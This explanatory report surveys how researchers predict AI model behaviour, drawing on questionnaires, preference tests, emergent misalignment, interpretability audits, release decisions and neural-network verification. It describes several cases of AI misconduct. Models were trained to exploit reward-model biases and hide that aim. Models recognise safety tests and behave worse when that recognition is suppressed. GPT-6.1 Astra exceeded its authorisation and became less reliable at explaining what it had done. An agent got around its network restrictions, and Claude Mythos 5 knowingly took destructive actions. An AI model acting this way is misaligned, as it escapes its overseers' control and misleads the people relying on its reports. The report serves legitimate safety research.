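Personality questionnaires are an easier way to measure a model's tendencies, but they predict even less. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 11 models with the Big Five, a standard set of broad traits such as conscientiousness and openness. The traits predicted almost nothing about the models' behaviour, even within one conversation. Questions about the specific behaviour predicted it better. On tasks that measured risk-taking, honesty and sycophancy (going along with others to please them), the average correlation between answers and behaviour was 0.40, which is similar to results for people but accounts for only about 16% of the variation in behaviour. On a fourth task, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers.

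Those results come from conversations in which the model could still see its questionnaire answers. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questionnaire and the task in separate conversations, the answers no longer predicted sycophancy. They still partly predicted honesty and implicit bias, where behaviour depended less on the immediate prompt. Separate conversations are more realistic, because a developer who interviews a model before release won't normally include the interview in every customer's prompt. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also concludes that self-reports can't predict concrete behaviour.

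### Whether preferences affect the work

A choice is stronger evidence of a model's values if the model has to act on it. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, asked 20 models to choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. The models tended to choose shorter versions of tedious tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically. They avoided questions whose honest answer the asker wouldn't want to hear. The gap between the most and least popular types of question was typically large enough to predict the choice between them about 97% of the time.

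As in *Utility Engineering*, the more capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences, although several also had a large bias towards one position on the page. Wang and colleagues think training objectives don't easily explain many of these preferences. If so, the developers could hardly have predicted them from those objectives and would have had to measure them.

People usually assign tasks to a model without letting it choose, so Zhou and Ackerman tested whether a model's preferences affect how well it works. They told models to imagine a writing competition whose sponsor would fund some outcome if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome was high in that model's own ranking, such as saving the lives of people it had favoured in earlier choices, and in the other it was low. A panel of three language models compared the two entries without knowing which was which.

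The entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, so the preferences made no detectable difference. The models were able to write better, because entries written when the prompt urged a strong effort won 76.8% of comparisons. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent preferences in a choice test aren't evidence that those preferences motivate a model in other settings.

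This result is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to predict what an agent will do from its utility function. But effort is only one way for values to affect behaviour. A person may care a great deal which charity receives a prize and still not write a better essay when their preferred charity stands to win. A model may also not treat the sponsor's promise as real. The experiment didn't test what an agent would do if its own action directly decided between two outcomes it had ranked.

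Models did write worse entries when the sponsor was going to fund something harmful. Those entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries for a competition that had no sponsor. Zhou and Ackerman used the same harmful causes for every model, choosing ones that developers had probably trained models to oppose. What training discouraged therefore predicted the quality of the work better than a model's individual ranking did.

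*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to testing direct action. It measures how much weight a model gives to its own payoff, its partner's payoff, inequality and the environment, then uses those preferences to predict the final round of several games. A final round has no later moves to plan for, so errors can't come from misjudging how far ahead the model plans. The predictions still differed from what happened, most consistently for the model's own payoff. For the partner and the environment, the effect of the errors varied by game and model.

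### Narrow training with broad effects

Everything so far applies to models whose weights stay the same, but developers often train a model further after measuring it. The earlier argument that a known goal leads to a safe result holds only if the goal lasts. Betley and colleagues showed that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a smaller set of examples) on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

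In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7% and lowered the average alignment score from 98.7 to 45.2. The model's score on MASK, a test of honesty, fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

Training the model on financial examples also changed its answers on other subjects, which is some evidence for general values. If the model consisted of thousands of unrelated habits, only its financial answers should have changed. Its answers on different subjects must have something in common, so a tester can treat bad answers on one subject as a warning about others.

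But the connection is loose. More than half of the fine-tuned model's answers didn't count as misaligned, and its honesty score fell by only about ten percentage points. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions. They could partly predict the pattern from activations recorded before fine-tuning. If the model had acquired a single harmful goal, we would expect it to behave badly more consistently, unless it was hiding the goal. A general tendency that each prompt strengthens or weakens fits these results better than a fixed utility function.

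Researchers can also deliberately change a model's preferences through training. Mazeika and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 10,000 choices made by a simulated citizens' assembly. On questions not used in training, the model's agreement with the assembly rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The researchers also found that larger models' answers to questions disfavored having their values changed, but they note that this doesn't show current models actively resisting such changes.

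Because a model's preferences are connected, we can infer many of them from a few, but a small amount of training can also change many at once. A developer who measures a model's preferences and then fine-tunes it on financial data can't assume that the old measurements still hold for medical advice. She should repeat the tests after each round of training and include subjects unrelated to the training data. These changes don't make the new model unpredictable from its weights, since fine-tuning changes the weights too.

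### Long conversations and agent runs

A model's behaviour may also drift during a long conversation, even though its weights don't change, because the text it is responding to keeps growing. Mazeika and colleagues tested for this by placing their preference questions after material from SWE-bench, a software benchmark, including code, a description of a fault and the model's own patch. They tracked the utilities of seven outcomes over ten checkpoints as the model saw more of the text. In GPT-4o mini, the trend lines had slopes between −0.06 and 0.07, on a utility scale that runs from about −3 to 3. GPT-4o's rankings were also similar with and without the software material.

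This suggests that length alone doesn't change a model's preferences much. However, a software log contains no reason to change a preference about saving a child or receiving a kayak. The text of a long agent run, by contrast, includes the agent's own earlier decisions, its failed attempts and sometimes messages from other agents. The log test also measured the preferences the model stated when asked, which could stay the same while its behavior changed.

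Relevant text in a model's context can change its behaviour quickly. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a policy tended to adopt it later in the same conversation without being told to. In the attack on Hugging Face, one agent recognised that it was going beyond its task and gave its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue. Neither case measures gradual drift over hundreds of steps. A developer could measure that by giving an agent the same decision at several points in a long run, keeping its real history in the prompt, and checking whether its actions change.

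### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of authorisation

Developers often train models to follow a norm, such as doing only what the user has authorised. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model didn't follow this norm reliably enough. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

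In internal tests, the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it had become less reliable at explaining what it had done. But it had got better at avoiding "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is finished. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that a different model was responsible for the 20 September incident, in which an agent in training got around its network restrictions.

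Predictions of GPT-6.1 Astra's behaviour based on OpenAI's intentions would have been too optimistic. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, would also have been an unreliable guide, since OpenAI had released that model and found GPT-6.1 Astra worse at staying within its limits. There had been some warning, however, as the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint.

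OpenAI's tests did let the company predict that the model would exceed its authority too often for a public release. The company could act on this without predicting any particular action. But the press reports give no rates, so we can't tell how much worse the model was than its predecessor or how often it would have exceeded its authority in ordinary use.

A change in priorities might explain the result. Finishing a task conflicts with staying within its limits only when the agent meets an obstacle it can't get past without exceeding its authority. Training an agent to be more persistent could then unintentionally weaken the norm of staying within limits. Jain said the balance between finishing tasks and respecting limits is difficult to find. This explanation is still a guess, because OpenAI has yet to investigate what caused the decline, though it plans to.

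If this is right, knowing that a model has learned a norm isn't enough to predict whether it will follow that norm. We also need to know what the model does when the norm prevents it from finishing its work. An agent might rank authorisation above success in a questionnaire and still carry on without authorisation when it is stuck. Asking GPT-6.1 Astra afterwards whether it had followed its instructions would have been a poor check, because its accounts of its own actions had also become less reliable.

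## What has been predicted by looking inside networks

A model's account of its own actions can be wrong, and behavioural tests cover only the situations someone has set up. Researchers can also look for evidence inside the network, and in several experiments they used it to predict something about the network's behaviour before they observed it. In most of these experiments they read activations rather than weights, which limits how far the predictions can be trusted on new inputs.

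### Reading activations and reading weights

Activation-based methods run the network on chosen inputs and study the intermediate numbers it computes, called activations. One of the simplest tools is a probe, a small model, often a weighted sum, trained to predict some fact from the activations. To build a probe for special-casing, researchers would record a coding agent's activations in runs where it special-cased a test and runs where it didn't, then fit the probe's weights to separate the two.

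Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned set. Researchers call these patterns features, and work out what a feature stands for by looking at the texts that activate it. They can also change a feature in the middle of a run and see how the output changes. These methods often reveal more than the output does, but researchers can still only record runs on a sample of the possible inputs.

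Weight-based methods study a network's weights, which stay the same from one input to the next. If the weight connecting one neuron to another is zero, the first never directly affects the second. But reading weights one at a time explains little about an ordinary network. Few of its weights are zero, and *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) points out that the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

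Parameter decomposition tries to solve this by splitting each table of weights, $W$, into simpler parts:

$$W = P_1 + P_2 + \cdots + P_k$$

One approach tries to split a network's weights into parts so that, for any one input, removing all but a few of them barely changes the output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) does this for small networks. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) also decomposes weights, to extract circuits. The parts are pieces of the network itself, so they don't change from one input to the next. But Bushnaq and colleagues find them by running the network on data, so the claim that the network doesn't need a certain part for a certain kind of input still rests on samples.

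### A chess network and a maze

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess engine. The full engine searches through possible games, but the network can also propose a move in a single pass, without search. The researchers tested whether that single pass takes later moves into account, using puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't, so that the solutions weren't too obvious.

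The chess network keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues replaced the list for one square with the list from a slightly altered position, and measured how much less likely the network became to choose the winning move. The drop was often large when the square was the one the player would move to on the following turn, after the opponent's reply. They then trained a probe to predict that later move from the activations before the network had made its first move, and the probe was right 92% of the time.

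This result is based on activations and applies to positions where the network finds a single best line of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), Diogo Cruz found signs that the same network processes positions up to seven moves ahead and considers alternative lines, but that this behavior varies a lot between positions. A prediction based only on the average could be badly wrong about how far ahead the network looks in a particular game.

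In *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023), Turner and colleagues looked for a goal inside a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse to cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. Before publishing their findings, Turner's team asked other researchers to write down what they expected, which made it harder for anyone to claim afterwards that the results were obvious.

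The team found eleven channels, or grids of activations, that tracked the position of the cheese. To test whether these channels guided the mouse, they wrote false positions into them. The mouse often went to the false position, even when they changed only one number in one channel. This is the kind of evidence that the earlier account of internal goals requires, since the network produced its own route to the altered target. But the edits gave only partial control, because the network had other representations of the cheese and the mouse was still drawn to the corner. Someone who found the cheese channels and concluded that the mouse wanted cheese would have made wrong predictions in many mazes.

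Turner's team also calculated the network's activations with cheese present minus those without it. Subtracting this difference from the network's activations removed the mouse's attraction to the cheese. The team soon applied the same arithmetic to a language model, GPT-2 XL, and changed the tone and subject of its text. Researchers now use such differences to predict how training will change a language model.

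### The audit of a model with a hidden objective

The maze and chess researchers knew roughly what they were looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could find an objective that nobody had described to them. The team first trained a language model on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The team then trained the language model to exploit 47 of the biases and not to admit to this aim.

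The model also exploited the other five, which it knew about only from the documents. The description "it does whatever it believes reward models prefer" predicts this behaviour, which its training never rewarded, while "it puts chocolate in recipes" would have been true but of little use.

Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to expose the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not find the objective.

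The three winning teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show how much the weights contributed, though the result is often cited in favour of interpretability. The training data included documents that came close to stating the objective. An ordinary model's training data may contain no such documents, because a goal that nobody planted could arise from millions of examples that each look harmless. The audit also involved only four teams and one model. It does show that investigators can discover a hidden objective without being told what to look for, and can use it to explain behaviour that would otherwise look like a set of odd habits.

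### Forecasting what training will do

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model misbehave more generally, as the last section described. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) investigates the cause. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on bad data. Several features had become more active. The most influential one, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Strengthening it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in a fine-tuned model reduced them.

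The researchers also mixed correct and incorrect training examples in different proportions. With only 5% of the examples incorrect, the feature was already more active, although their main test found no misaligned answers. The warning sign appeared in the activations before it appeared in the outputs, which is an advantage over testing. However, this prediction relied on earlier study of models that had gone wrong, which is how the researchers knew which feature to watch.

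In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) tried to make the forecast even earlier, before any fine-tuning. They studied three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up) in two small open models. For each trait, they recorded a model's activations while it followed instructions to display the trait, and again while it followed instructions to avoid it. The persona vector, $v$, is the difference between the average activations in the two cases.

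To assess a set of training examples, they compared each example's answer, $y_i$, with the answer the model would have given by itself, $y_i'$:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(a(x_i,y_i)-a(x_i,y_i')\bigr)\cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $x_i$ is the prompt and $a$ gives the average activations over an answer. If Δ is large for sycophancy, the examples are more sycophantic, as measured by the network's activations, than the answers the model would have written. Training on these examples should make the model more sycophantic. A company that wants to fine-tune a model on customer-service transcripts, for example, could calculate Δ first and remove the transcripts that contribute most to it.

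The forecasts were accurate enough to rank datasets. When Chen and colleagues applied the method to real conversations, examples with a high Δ produced more of the trait than randomly chosen ones. A language model had failed to flag some of these high-Δ examples as problematic.

After fine-tuning, the change in a model's activations along a trait's vector correlated with how strongly the model displayed that trait (0.76 to 0.97). It also correlated with how strongly the model displayed other traits (0.34 to 0.86), because the datasets tended to make several traits worse at once. The method is therefore better at predicting that a dataset will do damage than at predicting what kind, and it only covers traits for which someone has made a vector.

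### Words a model hasn't written

Probes and persona vectors need examples of what the researchers want to find. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a more open-ended method, the Jacobian lens, which produces a list of words for almost any set of activations. Gurnee and colleagues used it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The idea is to find out what each pattern of activations tends to make the model say, now or later. A small change in the activations at one layer spreads through the remaining layers and changes the final activations, which determine the scores of the possible tokens. For a small change, the effect is roughly proportional, so a table of numbers can describe it. Mathematicians call this table a Jacobian. The researchers averaged it over the positions in a thousand prompts:

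$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer ℓ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the list at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. Multiplying a list of activations by $J_\ell$ and then scoring the tokens in the usual way gives a ranking of words. Averaging removes most of the effects specific to one prompt, leaving the words that these activations generally make the model more likely to output.

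The words the lens shows often describe what the model is working on, even when it is writing about something else. Gurnee and colleagues told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. As the model copied the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones, though neither number appeared in the output.

The researchers call the part of the activations that the lens can express the J-space, and they tested whether it controls the model's answers. In one test, the model's activations represented soccer before it had named a sport. The researchers replaced the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, and the model answered "rugby". They also split the representations of many concepts into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part made up only 6–7% of a typical concept's variance (roughly, its squared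 size). Yet swapping the inside parts of two concepts brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the much larger outside parts.

Their most interesting prediction was about training. If a model reasons with the same representations it uses to report its thoughts, then training it to say something different when interrupted should also change what it does when uninterrupted. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect, but didn't train its behaviour in the original situations. Its behaviour in those situations improved measurably. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" now appeared in the J-space there, and removing them undid most of the improvement. The prediction covered only the direction of the change, not its size, but it wouldn't obviously have followed from other theories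 of how the model works.

The lens also helps with audits. In a model trained to please biased reward models, much like the one in the blind audit, the lens showed the words "reward" and "bias". In another model, disposed to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick". These words are useful clues, but someone who doesn't know what a model was trained on may find it hard to tell which of the many words shown matter.

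In some safety tests, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model recognised the situation as a test. When the researchers suppressed these representations, the model sometimes behaved maliciously where it had previously behaved well. If suppressing them makes the model respond as it would to a real situation, the result predicts what it would do in use. But researchers can't be sure that the suppression has no other effects. For example, a model that has lost its representation of "fictional" may also misunderstand a request to write a story.

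### Networks with few connections

All the results about language models so far depend on activations from chosen inputs. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made the weights themselves easier to read. They trained small transformers while forcing the vast majority of the weights to be zero, then cut away connections to look for the smallest set that could still perform a given task.

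At the same general accuracy, the circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models. One task was to close a piece of text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this is small enough to describe in full. One part detects that a quotation mark has occurred, another records which kind it was, and an attention operation copies that record to the place where the text ends.

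Another circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested, which helps the model close the right number of brackets. It does this by averaging over the earlier text, so the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. They tested this on inputs they designed, and the model made the mistake. This may be the clearest case of the kind of prediction interpretability researchers hope for, because they derived the failure from the mechanism before they had seen it.

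The method for finding circuits still uses sample inputs for each task, so it is only partly weight-based. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* comes closer to reading weights directly. It finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually. This isn't true of dense models, including Pythia-70M, a small language model that the study used for comparison.

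However, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, so no company is likely to build its main product this way. The researchers suggest connecting a sparse model to an existing dense one, so that the sparse model can serve as a readable replacement. A prediction about the dense model would then also depend on how closely the replacement matches it, and the two could differ on the unusual inputs that matter most for safety.

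### How reliable inspection could become

Amodei hopes that interpretability will eventually work like a medical scan. In the 2025 essay quoted at the beginning of this report, he describes a scan that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems, such as a tendency to deceive or to seek power, and sets Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027. He cites an audit with planted faults as a reason for optimism. He also wants to keep such scans separate from training. A model trained to pass a scan might learn to do so while still having the problems the scan was meant to find.

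Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, disagrees about how reliable these methods can be. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that no current approach, including interpretability, is on course to show with high reliability that a very capable system is safe. Interpretability tools miss part of what a network computes, researchers have no independent record of its thoughts to check the tools' results against, and they can't easily confirm that they've found everything. Studying behaviour also has serious weaknesses, since a capable system could recognise a test. He would therefore combine interpretability with many other imperfect methods that fail in different ways.

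The two views are closer than they look. Detecting most problems would be a great achievement, but it wouldn't show that a particular system has none. A company would certainly want to use a scan that found nine faults in ten, though it would be rash to rely entirely on a clean result.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott argue that networks are complex systems, like weather or brains, whose behaviour comes from huge numbers of small interactions. A model may take up a terabyte, and they doubt that anyone could explain it simply enough for a person to understand without leaving out what matters. They add that years of work on one promising technique after another have produced little of practical use.

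Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is strongest against explaining everything neuron by neuron. It is much weaker against limited claims, just as the complexity of an agent's behaviour doesn't rule out coarse-grained predictions about it. They accept this, and recommend working from the top down by finding patterns across many neurons that correspond to things like honesty. Persona vectors are very close to this approach. Their complaint about usefulness is also somewhat out of date, since the forecasts from training data and the Jacobian lens both came later.

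Others still want to reverse-engineer networks completely, and Leo Gao makes the case for this in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). A top-down method finds patterns somebody thought to look for, but a full account of a network's mechanism could reveal a problem nobody had imagined. It should also hold up better in new situations, as the prediction about brackets did. Researchers can also test their work strictly by removing every part of the network their explanation leaves out and checking whether the network still does the task.

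Passing that test on a few tasks doesn't amount to explaining a whole model. Finding minimal circuits can be infeasible in the worst case, as discussed earlier, and researchers have so far completely explained only small pieces of small networks. Full reverse-engineering would be very useful if it succeeded, but a developer who has to decide next month whether to release a model can't rely on it.

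### Showing that something is absent

Showing that a network doesn't represent something is harder than showing that it does, because researchers have to rule out every place it could be and every form it could take, rather than find it once. This is the hardest problem in using interpretability to predict that a system is safe, and it remains hard even if the tools explain nearly everything.

A sparse autoencoder can reproduce 99% of the squared length of a vector of activations and still miss what decides whether a later neuron fires. Suppose the vector has length 100. Its squared length is 10,000, so the unexplained remainder has a squared length of 100 and a length of 10. If the later neuron's weights have length 1 and it switches on when its weighted sum passes 5, the remainder alone could contribute as much as 10 to that sum.

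Experiments with the Jacobian lens show that the J-space largely controls what the model reports about its thoughts, even though it never accounts for more than 10% of the variance in the activations. An explanation that covered only the rest of the variance would miss the part most useful for an audit.

The lens can miss information that a model uses without representing it in the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. The model continued it correctly, but the word "adjective" appeared in the lens only when they asked about the part of speech. The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its results are mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. A model may therefore be deceiving someone even if the word "deceive" never appears in the lens.

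A defender of the lens could reply that carrying out a plan to deceive, unlike grammar, takes flexible reasoning, and that the model is bad at complex reasoning without its J-space. Anthropic reports, in a plain-language account of the research, that a model without it still converses normally and recalls simple facts but loses its higher-order abilities. If all elaborate plans have to pass through a small space that researchers can read, researchers need to search only that space. This is probably the most promising way to argue that deception is absent from a large model. But the argument depends on a claim about every possible plan, and the evidence comes from the tasks that the researchers tried. Deception that had become automatic might not need the J-space.

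The backup components mentioned earlier add to the difficulty. Even if removing one component stops a bad behaviour in every test, a backup may restore it on other inputs.

Planted faults can help to measure how much a clean result is worth. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden harmful objective, and that a method finds 75% of the objectives that researchers plant and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the probability falls to

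$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.25}{0.10 \times 0.25 + 0.90} \approx 2.7\%$$

That reduction is useful, though 2.7% is still high if the harm would be catastrophic. The calculation assumes that the method finds natural objectives as well as it finds planted ones. Planted objectives usually come from a short burst of training on one theme, which may leave an unusually clear trace. Nobody knows how well the rate carries over to natural objectives, because there is no set of models with known natural objectives to test it on.

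If no chain of nonzero connections leads from one part of a sparse network to another, the first part can't influence the second on any input. Researchers can therefore prove the absence of influence without sampling any inputs. In a dense network, nearly everything connects to nearly everything else, so they would have to show that the influence is small, which requires a calculation over all possible inputs.

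### Internal evidence in a release decision

Anthropic has used interpretability in its safety assessments for longer than most developers, so its releases give a good idea of how much this evidence counts in practice. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. In the system card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and cites a company-wide report from August for the reasoning.

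Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that rating on a chain of eight claims. One is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects most of their behaviour. Four further claims support it. Three concern experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, and the way Anthropic trained the current models. The fourth rests on Anthropic's alignment assessment, which is where the argument uses evidence from a model's internals. Other claims in the chain concern whether models could act covertly and whether safeguards would prevent the harm. Some of those safeguards, such as sandboxes and monitoring, would help even if nobody understood the network.

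Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 is mostly about behaviour. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) bases its claims about alignment on an automated audit that puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Opus 5.5 had the best scores of any model so far, and Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Anthropic acknowledges that the testing still has limits. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, tested the model's ability to do AI research by sending it prompts through an interface, and didn't try to assess its alignment.

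The system cards for two slightly earlier models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, put the analyses of internals under a heading about the reliability of the alignment assessment. This suggests that Anthropic uses internal evidence largely to check whether it can trust its behavioural tests. In the Mythos 5.1 card, these analyses take up about four of the assessment's 49 pages, though page counts are a crude measure of importance.

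The main worry is that a model might behave well because it recognises a test. In assessments of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeated some behavioural tests with the models' internal representations of being tested suppressed. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that the model's activations could largely distinguish tests from real use, although this distinction had so far affected its behaviour only modestly. Without looking inside the models, the company would have had to rely on what they wrote about being tested. Such statements may become less informative, since Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

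Internal evidence can also help to separate goals from mistakes, which behaviour alone can't do. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to finish a user's task. Anthropic concluded from its interpretability analyses that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive while it took them. If so, teaching the model which actions are off limits wouldn't be enough to prevent them, because it already represents them as violations and takes them anyway.

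Yet the evidence that changed the overall risk rating came from the models' behaviour. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low for Opus 5 in July and as low for Mythos 5.1 in early September. It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. According to the August report, its assessment could still be wrong if models have stronger covert abilities or recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, or if some misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Anthropic can't yet rule out any of these possibilities by inspecting the network.

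## Proofs and probability estimates computed from weights

To rule out a behaviour by inspecting a network, a developer needs a limit on how often it occurs that also holds for untested inputs. The two main ways to get one from the weights are to prove that no input in some range produces the behaviour, or to estimate how often it will occur, even if it is too rare to turn up in testing. A proof gives a firmer answer than an estimate, but both methods have so far worked only on networks far smaller than current language models.

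### Carrying a range through a network

Agarwal's experiment, described earlier, used interval bound propagation, which is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose a network has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and each can be anything from 0 to 1. The network has two ReLUs, and its output $y$ is their sum:

$$a=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2),\qquad b=\max(0,\;x_2-x_1),\qquad y=a+b$$

The difference $x_1-x_2$ ranges from −1 to 1, with the minimum at $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$. After the ReLU, $a$ lies between 0 and 1, and $b$ has the same bounds, so $y$ lies between 0 and 2.

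Larger networks need only a general rule for weighted sums, which Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, state as part of a more elaborate method. If each input $x_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$, and $c$ is a constant, the smallest possible value of the sum is

$$\min\Bigl(\sum_i w_i x_i + c\Bigr)=\sum_{w_i>0} w_i\,l_i+\sum_{w_i<0} w_i\,u_i+c$$

In words, we take the lowest value of every input with a positive weight and the highest value of every input with a negative weight. Swapping $l$ and $u$ gives the largest possible value.

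The range from 0 to 2 is correct but too wide. Since $a$ is positive only when $x_1$ is larger, and $b$ only when $x_2$ is larger, they can't both be positive, and $y$ never exceeds 1. The method gives the wider range because it stores a separate range for each ReLU and doesn't record how their values are related. If a developer wanted to prove that $y$ stays below 1.5, the method would fail even though the claim is true, which verification researchers call a false alarm.

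A second layer makes the problem worse. Let

$$c=\max(0,\;a+b),\qquad d=\max(0,\;1-a-b),\qquad z=c+d$$

The new output, $z$, is exactly 1 for every input, because $d$ always makes up the difference between $a+b$ and 1. But the ranges for $c$ and $d$ are 0 to 2 and 0 to 1, so the method can prove only that $z$ lies between 0 and 3. In a deep network, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide and adds its own error, until the final range is too wide to prove anything useful.

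One remedy is to split the inputs into cases. If $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$, then $b$ is 0 and $y$ is at most 1, and the opposite case gives the same limit. This method is exact, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs.

Another remedy is to keep a formula for each ReLU instead of two numbers. For any $t$ between −1 and 1, max(0, t) is at most (t + 1)/2. So $a$ is at most $(x_1-x_2+1)/2$ and $b$ is at most $(x_2-x_1+1)/2$. When we add these limits, the inputs cancel, which gives the exact answer that $y$ is at most 1. Verifiers for large networks mostly rely on such straight-line limits, a method called linear relaxation. The limits are rarely exact in a real network, but they preserve some of the relationships between neurons' values that plain ranges lose.

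### What verifiers can certify

Transformers are harder to verify than plain ReLU networks because attention multiplies uncertain numbers together. Suppose $q$ and $k$ both lie between 0 and 2. Their product is at most $2q$, because $k$ can't exceed 2, and likewise at most $2k$. Which limit is tighter depends on the values of $q$ and $k$. If $q$ is 0.5 and $k$ is 2, the product is 1, $2q$ is also 1, and $2k$ is 4. If we swap the two values, $2k$ becomes the tighter limit.

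Earlier verifiers always used the same type of limit. Keeping both types would be more precise, but the number of formulas would grow exponentially as they pass through the network. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses a blend of the two, which in this example is (1 − α)2q + α2k. The blend is a valid limit for any α from 0 to 1. The verifier adjusts thousands of these blends, much as training adjusts weights, until it proves the property or stops without a proof.

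They tested it on transformers that classify reviews as positive or negative. The largest has six layers and roughly 9 million weights, not counting its vocabulary. For a given sentence, the verifier tries to prove that the classification stays the same when the list of numbers representing one word changes by up to a distance ε. With one layer, the new method did about as well as the previous best. With six layers, it could prove this for distances up to 3.6 times as large, as we would expect if errors build up from layer to layer.

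Such a certificate covers a change to only one word of one sentence, and it covers a synonym only if the synonym's numbers lie within ε of the original word's. To prove that no prompt makes a model write malware, a developer would have to cover a far larger range of inputs, and wider ranges make the final limits looser.

The softmax in attention causes further error, and Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found an exact way to handle one part of it. If a verifier has only a range for each attention score, it must compute the lowest weighted average those scores could produce. With 64 positions, there are 2^64 combinations of highest and lowest scores, but they prove that checking 65 is enough once the positions are sorted. On some small attention blocks, their verifier took less than a tenth of a second per trial, while one that split the inputs into cases took about five minutes and certified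 fewer of them.

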